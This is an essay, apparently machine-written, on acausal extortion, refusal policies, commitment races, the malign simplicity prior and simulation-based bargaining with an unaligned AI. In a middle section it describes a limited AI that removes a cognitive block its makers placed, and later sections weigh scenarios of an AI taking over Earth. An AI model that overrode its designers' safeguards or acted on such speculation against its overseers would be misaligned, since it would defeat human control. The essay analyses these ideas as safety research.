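The person who asked about acausal extortion on LessWrong was not satisfied by the many-gods objection. Even though rival demands may give nobody a reason to obey any particular being, someone seems to face punishment either way if one being would punish them for ordering chocolate ice cream and another for ordering vanilla. On this view, learning that such threats are possible is dangerous, because threateners have no reason to target people who have never heard of the threats.

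Porter answered that these beings cannot coerce someone who does not know what they want. He asked the newcomer to take the perspective of a threatener that wants to promote its values in a world it cannot reach, and tries to do so by copying people who have a vague idea of acausal extortion but no idea of its wishes. Porter could not see how that would be rational.

The cost condition supports him. Someone who would have ordered chocolate half the time, and who now believes that unknown beings have strong views about ice cream, will still order chocolate half the time. Compliance does not rise, so a being that punished this person would use up resources and gain nothing. The newcomer still assumes that the beings would punish people, even though raising compliance was their only reason to do so.

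Some beings might punish people for no further purpose. But they would not need their victims to have heard of acausal threats, so a person who learns about such threats does not give these beings a new reason to act. They also make no difference to what TOM should do, because a being that would punish TOM equally for planting and for not planting has a stake of zero in TOM's sum. One participant pointed out that it is just as easy to imagine beings that reward people whatever they do.

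The newcomer also suggested that an alien controlling a superintelligence might make more credible threats than the superintelligence itself, because a human could model the alien's simpler mind. A simpler mind would take less computing power to simulate, but that would not help anyone find out which alien exists or what it wants. As another participant replied, people know nothing about aliens and find even one another hard to predict.

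Porter's answer is strongest when the target knows nothing about what is demanded. If TOM thinks some demands are more likely than others, a being that wants one of the likelier acts may get slightly more compliance by threatening TOM. Whether the threat is then worth making depends on what the being gains and what it gives up to make it. TOM can prevent even this small increase in compliance by not acting on its guesses about what is demanded.

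### Refusing threats from anyone

A refusal policy is a settled disposition to refuse threats, whoever makes them. If TOM has one, *r* is zero for every threatener, including those it has never thought of. Critch hoped that civilisations might jointly adopt norms against extortion, but TOM can refuse alone.

TOM can follow this policy without choosing among models, because refusing means doing what it would have done if it had never considered any threats. It plants a garden if it wanted one anyway, and otherwise leaves the plot bare. An agent that did the *opposite* of what threateners wanted would need to know their wishes, and anyone who understood the agent could control it by demanding the opposite of what they wanted.

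The usual argument for such a policy comes from ordinary blackmail. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Schwarz gives the example of Donald, who has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy, who has found out. If Donald refuses to pay, his secret comes out and Stormy is exposed as a blackmailer, so both suffer. Donald would rather pay, and because Stormy knows this, she blackmails him. If she knew he would refuse even when refusing hurt him, she would leave him alone. Followers of functional decision theory refuse for this reason.

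Whether the policy is worthwhile depends on how well the blackmailer can predict people. Suppose she misjudges both payers and refusers with probability *e*, and blackmails only those she expects to pay. If paying costs *d* and exposure costs *L*, refusing is the better policy when

*e* × *L* < (1 − *e*) × *d*.

If the blackmailer misjudges 1 per cent of people, the demand is $1,000 and exposure would cost $10,000, refusers lose $100 on average and payers lose $990. If the demand is instead $1 and exposure would cost $1,000,000, refusers lose $10,000 on average and payers lose 99 cents. Refusing would then be better only if the blackmailer misjudged fewer than about one person in a million.

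This calculation assumes that complying with a threat works. Without that assumption, it doesn't show that refusal is a poor policy against beings that threaten something terrible and ask for little. Donald knows whom to pay and how much, and payment keeps his secret. TOM has no comparable way to protect itself. If its guess about what a being wants is no better than chance, acting on that guess is as likely to bring a punishment as to avert one, and TOM has used its resources for nothing.

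### When the threatener commits too

A threatener can adopt its own policy of punishing refusal whether or not punishing does any good. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, compares the situation to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, unless the other has done the same. Agents who think only about consequences therefore have a reason to commit as early as possible, perhaps before they have thought carefully. How early a commitment is depends on how much each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time.

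Suppose a threatener commits to punishing refusers without first finding out who they are. If a fraction *q* of its targets comply because of the threat, the commitment pays when

*q* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × *C*.

With the earlier gain of 10^6 and cost of 10^3, *q* must be at least about 0.001 for the commitment to be worthwhile. One agent's refusal may not deter such a being, since what matters is how many of its possible targets would give in to its particular demand. If every target gave in to somebody but chose at random among 10,000 rivals, *q* would be 0.0001, and the commitment's expected cost would exceed its expected gain. The selection problem can therefore discourage even a threatener that commits without looking.

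Refusers can also come into conflict with each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying but have different ideas of a fair bargain. Each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they end up at war. TOM has a similar difficulty telling threats from trades. Withholding a favour and inflicting a penalty may make the same difference to TOM, and they differ only in what TOM would have received if the other being had never considered TOM.

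*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from 2025, recommends that an agent commit to refusing threats before it simulates anyone. A threatener that later examined the agent would find that threatening it was useless. The Threat Game supports this advice because the player who looks first and then makes the best reply is at a disadvantage.

If both sides commit without looking at each other, their commitments may be incompatible. The author proposes penalties that increase gradually. For example, if two agents each demand 51 per cent of a pie, each destroys whatever the other has above 49 per cent, plus another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent, which is wasteful but not a disaster. Under the same rule, two agents that demanded 60 per cent would keep 20 per cent each, and two that demanded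 67 per cent would keep nothing. The scheme works only if the agents already have similar ideas about what is fair.

A few days later the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might do well to make an exception for opponents that bound themselves without knowing about the exception. Giving in to them would not seem to encourage them, since they could not have been counting on it. But if many agents reasoned this way, opponents would benefit from binding themselves blindly, and the race would resume. A commenter had already argued that refusing to give in can still discourage opponents from binding themselves in the first place, even if they can't change their minds afterward. The author thought this might be right but was less sure than before that such races end fairly.

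Some of these problems may be easier for AIs that can inspect each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, suggests that AIs might make their commitments credible by delegating to subagents whose instructions others can audit. TOM and EGBERT can't use this method because neither can audit anything in the other's universe.

### Does refusing depend on functional decision theory?

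Schwarz thinks that followers of functional decision theory choose badly when somebody actually blackmails them. If a person can avoid ruin by paying $1 once, and is certain never to face a similar situation again, Schwarz thinks the person should clearly pay. Even if people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed, this person already has been and can no longer avoid it. A defender replied that the person cannot be sure of being in the real situation, and may be only a hypothetical version whom the blackmailer is considering. Schwarz was not persuaded, but admitted that neither side could prove its case from neutral premises.

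Schwarz also questions whether functional decision theorists do better overall. They may face less blackmail, but once it happens, people who pay do better. Their success also depends on their surroundings, since somebody might punish anyone who followed the theory. Similarly, one can imagine a being that punishes TOM for having a refusal policy, and another that punishes it for not having one. TOM has no more evidence for either than for EGBERT and EGBERT-2. A being that wanted TOM to be more compliant in general would also gain little, since most of TOM's obedience would go to its rivals.

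Another objection is that TOM has no good way to calculate how much its refusal reduces the number of threats in other universes. To do so, it would have to ask, as functional decision theorists do, what would happen if a mathematical function returned a different answer from the one it does return. Schwarz points out that this supposes something impossible, like a largest prime number, and that there is no good account of what would follow.

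Someone who rejects functional decision theory can still refuse. Schwarz suggests changing what the agent cares about instead of how it decides. If Donald is so proud that he would rather take Stormy down with him than give in, refusing is the best choice even for a causal decision theorist, and Stormy has the same reason to leave him alone. TOM does not need pride to refuse, because it faces no demand that it could satisfy for $1.

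## Could a far more capable mind solve the problem?

Much of the reassurance about acausal threats depends on the limits of human minds. Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth knew enough to be blackmailed this way. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agreed that such extortion probably doesn't work between humans and AIs. But the commenter was "pretty worried" about what happens once advanced AI exists, whether or not it shares human goals, because the argument would no longer apply. The commenter thought fully understanding the issue would require solving philosophical problems that people probably won't solve soon without a superintelligence's help.

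Part of TOM's ignorance comes from a shortage of computing power. A far more capable TOM could run complete programs for billions of possible beings and learn what each would demand and whether it would follow through. It could simulate evolution under many sets of physical laws and see which kinds of mind tend to appear. But it still wouldn't know which of those beings exist, just as it couldn't learn whether B was real by running B's program. More computing power also wouldn't settle which programming language TOM should measure simplicity in, or give de Blanc's endless sums a total.

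If EGBERT searches for TOM by simulating every candidate, a million times as much computing power makes up for only 20 missing bits of information.

Greater ability could even make a mind easier to threaten. Humans are protected by being unable to tell sincere threateners from bluffers, and an AI that could tell them apart would lose that protection.

### Keeping an AI from thinking about the question

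Yudkowsky proposed designing the first advanced AIs so that they never think about distant superintelligences. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, from a website that explained topics in AI safety and mathematics, gives four dangers as reasons:

- The AI might simulate a hostile superintelligence that then escapes its control.
- It might conclude that it is probably in a simulation, and that the true causes of its experiences are whatever the simulators want them to be.
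- It might give in to blackmail from a being it has modelled.
- It might harm conscious beings that it creates while modelling an alien civilisation.

No known task requires a limited AI to think about such minds, but an advanced AI would naturally do so when considering, for instance, why astronomers have found no sign of aliens.

Arbital's companion page, *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, explains the danger from simulations. Suppose designers want an AI to do what its programmers really want, and the AI identifies the programmers as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. If a distant superintelligence runs enough copies of the AI, the most likely cause of those keystrokes is the superintelligence. The two never communicate, so the harm comes from the AI's own model of the superintelligence. The superintelligence would rather not run the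 copies if the AI will expect them anyway, so it is tempted to bluff.

A commenter on the Arbital proposal found the worry about hostile simulated minds "really unconcerning". They argued that it would matter only if speculating about aliens had become an AI's best way of getting smarter, and by then people would need the AI to judge its own robustness correctly anyway. They also feared that far-fetched warnings would discredit serious ones. The reply was that designers might hold back a powerful AI, which could then contain a smaller mind that nobody was holding back. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought the proposed exclusion was futile because a sophisticated AI will also think of any scenario that humans can imagine.

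Another participant hoped that experience would correct the AI. If it expected simulators to interfere on a hundred occasions and they never did, it should learn to stop expecting them. The reply was that the AI's belief in simulators might be true, in which case a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would not remove it. Copies of an early AI would take few resources to run, so a distant being might run millions.

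A 2024 LessWrong post, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, describes how an exclusion might fail. A limited AI reads a science fiction story in which the heroes cannot tell who is sending them messages. It sees that it is in a similar position with its makers, and when it tries to think about distant superintelligences, it notices a strange block. Its makers probably put the block there to protect it, but a hostile superintelligence posing as them might have put it there instead, so the AI feels obliged to remove the block and check. The post recommends making the AI resistant to exploitation instead, though its author has no idea how.

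The story gives a reason to think an exclusion would be unstable, but no reason to think resistance is easier to build. The AI's suspicion is also an instance of the selection problem. An acausal threat works only on a target that thinks about the threatener, so a being that wanted to make one would have no use for the block. To suspect the block, the AI has to imagine a being that has already manipulated it and wants to hide this, and it has no more evidence for that being than for any other.

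### How a simplicity prior could single out simulators

In a 2016 blog post, Christiano gave the most developed argument that an agent could single out some simulators without observing them. The argument is that a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to shorter programs, may favour worlds whose inhabitants are trying to influence whoever uses it. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains it with the example of predicting what a certain person will type next. Any program that prints what the person has typed so far is a candidate, and it doesn't matter how long the program takes to run. The argument then has four steps:

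1. A very short program can contain a universe with intelligent life. In one language, six bytes are enough for the rules of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes would cover the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a way of reading an output from some of the cells.
2. The inhabitants discover that their physics is simple. They realise that their universe has weight in simplicity priors, and that short programs would read their output from places that are easy to describe.
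3. They look for people in other universes who use such a prior to make important decisions. They then write accurate predictions for those people in the places where a short program would read them.
4. At a crucial moment they change the prediction to bring about the decision they want.

The simulators can ignore most users of simplicity priors. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion of these users have a prior that favours the simulators' universe, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By concentrating on those cases, the simulators could increase their weight there by a factor of 10^9 to 10^12.

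If this is right, TOM does not have to pick EGBERT arbitrarily. It can use its prior to pick out the simulators with the shortest descriptions, and if it is capable enough, it could estimate what they want by studying which civilisations arise in simple universes. A reviewer of Xu's post calls this study "metacosmology" and thinks the danger extends to any powerful AI that prefers simple explanations and frames its hypotheses in terms of its own observations. Another commenter could not imagine being 95 per cent confident in any such argument, if only because they were unsure whether metacosmology was the right thing to think about.

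The argument depends on small differences in length, because the weights depend on the difference between two lengths, not their ratio. Xu estimates that the observations leading up to an important decision contain at least a megabyte of information. If specifying the simulators' universe makes their program 16 bytes longer than an honest description of the same observations, its weight is smaller by a factor of 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, even if both are a megabyte long.

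The simulators therefore have to save those bytes somewhere else, and Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, explains how they might. An honest program has to specify the laws of our universe and then pick out one observer from everything in it, including dust clouds and the insides of stars. The simulators' program has to specify their laws as well as ours, but they care only about decision-makers, so it needs less information to pick out the observer. Suppose specifying their laws takes 128 bits. If considering only decision-makers saves 160 bits, their program has about four billion (2^32) times the weight of the honest one. If it saves only 100 bits, the honest program has about 270 million (2^28) times the weight of theirs. Wyeth could not tell whether the bits saved would outnumber the bits needed to specify the simulators' laws.

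Wyeth once thought that the argument did not describe an attack, because if the best way of reasoning concludes that we are in a simulation, we should believe it too. Wyeth later abandoned this view because an agent that uses this prior doesn't expect to be running on a computer inside the world it is predicting. The agent is therefore surprised that its observations come from a robot's sensors rather than a random dust cloud, and simulators interested in thinking machines would explain the coincidence. People already know that anything reasoning about the world is part of it, so they have less to explain.

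Wyeth still guesses that the problem does not arise in practice. The simulators' universe would have to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly quickly, and its inhabitants would need vast computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes. Each important moment that passes without interference is also evidence against such simulators. Wei Dai replied that the simulators could keep starting new simulations from an undisturbed copy, so their total weight would not fall. Wyeth answered that each hypothesis must also specify when the interference happens, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so the agent would eventually learn that it was safe, though this might take many years.

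### Rival simulators and what they can know

Xu gives two replies to the objection that simulators with different wishes would cancel each other out. The first is that weight falls so quickly with length that a single simple universe may dominate any particular decision. The second is that rival simulators could share their influence. If a hundred universes have equal weight, the simulators in each could interfere with a probability of 1 per cent and would get, on average, a hundredth of what is at stake.

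Sharing would give the simulators a reason to try, but it wouldn't tell TOM whose turn it was. Dominance would be more useful to TOM, but which universe dominates depends on the programming language. Xu describes a defence based on this dependence, in which people could let some very precise detail of history determine which version of the prior they use. Simulators would then have to reproduce that history exactly to find out whether it favoured them.

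Another critic argued that the inhabitants of a program cannot see which parts of their universe the program reads as output. For every program that prints 1 when a cell is on, the critic said, an equally likely one prints 0, so the inhabitants would not know what they were predicting. Xu assumes that reading a cell directly is simpler than reading it and reversing the result. The answer again depends on the few bits needed to specify a reversal.

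*Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) raises a more basic objection. No computer can calculate the full simplicity prior, so simulators inside a program cannot work out what people using the prior will predict well enough to influence those predictions usefully. They could instead simulate people who use a practical approximation. But anyone who needs an answer in a reasonable time will favour fast programs, and simulating whole universes to predict one person's typing is extremely slow, so the simulators would have little influence on the approximation.

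A commenter replied that manipulation doesn't require a complete simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess whose advice it will trust without building a copy of it. This is true, but the expert, unlike the simulators, has met the government and the other nine experts. The simulators would need a prediction method that was much faster than the one they wanted to influence and still accurate enough to be useful, and nobody has shown that such a method exists.

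If they did succeed, a policy of refusing threats might not protect TOM, because such a policy works only when the agent can recognise a threat. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one participant suggested that an agent could refuse to do what such simulators want, leaving them no reason to interfere. Another replied that the agent would experience the interference only as ordinary beliefs about the world, and that it needs some beliefs to choose anything.

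*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) removes the simplicity prior from the argument. In its story, humans ask a superintelligent oracle whether their president will later approve of going to war with neighbouring aliens, or of giving in to the aliens' demands. Humans would almost certainly win the war. But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at such a moment takes few resources, so there are probably millions of simulations for every real case. It judges that the aliens' values are more common in the multiverse than human ones, so most simulators would want the aliens to win and would show a simulated oracle a president who was pleased with surrender. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of surrender.

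According to Matolcsi, the humans' main mistake was to ask what was probable instead of what would do the most good. Suppose there are a million simulated oracles for each real one, but a real oracle's decision affects a billion times as much as a simulated one's. An oracle is then almost certainly simulated, but if it multiplies each probability by what is at stake, the real world counts a thousand times as much as the simulations. A TOM that cared about its effects on the world could ignore EGBERT's trillion copies for the same reason, though a TOM that cared mainly about its own fate could not.

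The story also assumes that the oracle can work out what most simulators want. A powerful mind could estimate this better than a person could, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give each possible universe, and the answer would depend on its prior.

### Offering to simulate an AI later

In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested that people could protect themselves from an AI by using its doubts about whether it was in a simulation. Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) develops the idea. Suppose humanity one day builds a superintelligence that shares its goals and gains control of much of the universe. Humanity could then use a small part of those resources to simulate many civilisations on the verge of building advanced AI. When an AI with other goals takes over one of these simulated civilisations, the simulators watch what it does.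 If it binds itself never to harm the humans and lets them live freely on Earth, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. If it doesn't, they give it at most a server to run on. Matolcsi rejects threatening the AI with torture, mostly for moral reasons.

An AI that takes over the real Earth would not know whether it was in one of these simulations. Let *p* be the probability that it is. Sparing humanity gains it ten planets if it is in such a simulation, and otherwise loses it one, so it should spare them if

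10*p* > 1 − *p*,

which is true when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The AI has to bind itself before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is being simulated. The offer is therefore aimed at an AI that can defeat humans but can't yet see through the simulation, and a far more capable mind might not be moved by it.

The selection problem arises here too, because other simulators might reward the AI for doing the opposite. If *q* is the probability that it is in a simulation run by beings who would pay ten planets for harming humans, the condition becomes

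10*p* − 10*q* > 1 − *p* − *q*.

If *p* is 0.3, the offer still works when *q* is 0.25, but not when it is 0.26. Human simulators therefore don't have to be the only candidates, but they must be clearly more likely than any simulators who want the reverse.

Matolcsi admits that the AI might think of so many possible simulators that it ignores them all, or obeys whichever seem most likely, whether or not they are friendly. But Matolcsi thinks few candidates would be as likely as a successful humanity. Someone who simulates Earth just before it builds advanced AI is probably interested in that period, and the descendants of people who lived through it have an obvious reason to be interested. Unaligned AIs that took over might also run such simulations, but Matolcsi sees no reason to expect more simulations from them than from humans. The AI could also read the proposal, which is evidence that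 some people would carry it out.

This is a much better answer than TOM could give about EGBERT, because it relies on ordinary evidence: the AI has met humans, read what they wrote and learned to predict what they approve of. That evidence is still indirect, since it concerns people who might become simulators, not simulators the AI has observed. An AI that won might also simulate its earlier self and reward the copies for taking over. Matolcsi did not know how to weigh that possibility.

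Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, objected that humanity's chance of success might be too small for the offer to be worth anything. Soares imagined that humanity needed 75 lucky coin flips to succeed, in a universe that splits into branches at each quantum event. The successful branches would then have 2^−75 of the total weight, or about 3 × 10^−23. If there are 10^22 stars within reach, all of them would together be worth about a quarter of a star to the AI. Matolcsi replied that the simulators could come from any civilisation similar enough to ours, including ones whose history diverged 200 years ago, so the chance could be much larger.

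Soares also doubted that the survivors could guess what an AI in another branch wanted, since one might value paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi's simulators do not have to guess. They know roughly how such AIs come into being, so they can watch each one develop and then ask what it wants. EGBERT does not know even roughly how TOM came to exist.

In a later discussion, Matolcsi said it was a hard question how an AI could know to please humans rather than simulators who care about octopuses or about leaving rocks unbroken. The suggested answer was that the winners in branches that separated at the start of the AI race, for instance on the day ChatGPT came out, could first make a deal with one another and then extend it to branches that separated earlier. The other participant thought an AI could simply be kind to every weaker agent, since the universe has room for them all.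 Matolcsi doubted that it would have room if "agent" could mean almost anything, and expected trade to be harder with more distant beings, whose values are harder to guess.

*If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, a LessWrong post, argues that the simulators' original purpose hardly matters. Even people who simulated Earth for entertainment would learn who gained power after advanced AI and what they wanted, and could sell that information to neighbours interested in acausal trade. A critic replied that nobody has a decision theory sound enough to establish that acausal trade happens at all. The critic added that there are too many civilisations to simulate them all, so traders would have to rely on samples, and a civilisation could then benefit without contributing. The post's defender answered that if each civilisation simulated a million others, each would be simulated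 a million times on average, and could be rewarded according to how it treated those in its own simulations. But the number could vary widely between civilisations. If traders mostly simulate typical ones, an unusual one may never be simulated, and it has no way of finding out.
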